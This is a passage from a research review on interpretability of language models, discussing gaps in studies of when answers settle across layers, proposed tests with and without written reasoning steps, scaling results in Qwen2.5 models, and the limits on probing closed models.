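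None of the studies tests the interval between the first probe-correct layer and the first joint-correct layer in written reasoning. The closest is the comparison of Patchscopes with the two lenses, but neither lens is a probe trained on correct answers. The studies also don't test whether later layers overwrite correct answers in written reasoning. A misleading argument doesn't test this because it changes the model's context, whereas in the code study later layers replaced the right digit while the prompt stayed the same.

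For such a test, CSD's receiving prompt would have to leave out the written steps as well as the program. If a model writes out the pairs of the loop program, the 5 appears in its text before the final answer, so a late layer could simply copy it. Researchers could then compare the same programs with and without written steps to see whether fewer fail to settle when the model can write down intermediate values.

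Larger models may behave differently. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, the share of resolved programs rose from 18% at 0.5 billion parameters to 50.3% at 14 billion. A much larger model might solve nearly all of these programs, and studying its failures would then require harder ones. Even among the sizes tested, results don't always change steadily with size. In Qwen2.5, the agreement that Li and colleagues measured was 72.4% at 7 billion parameters, 50.1% at 14 billion and 66.3% at 32 billion.

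Outsiders usually can't take these readings on the most capable closed models, because probes, lenses and state transfers all require access to hidden states. Developers can study their own models, as Anthropic did with the Jacobian lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders could measure δ on a closed model if the provider revealed the probabilities of chosen continuations. That would show where in the text the model's preference settled, but not at which layer.
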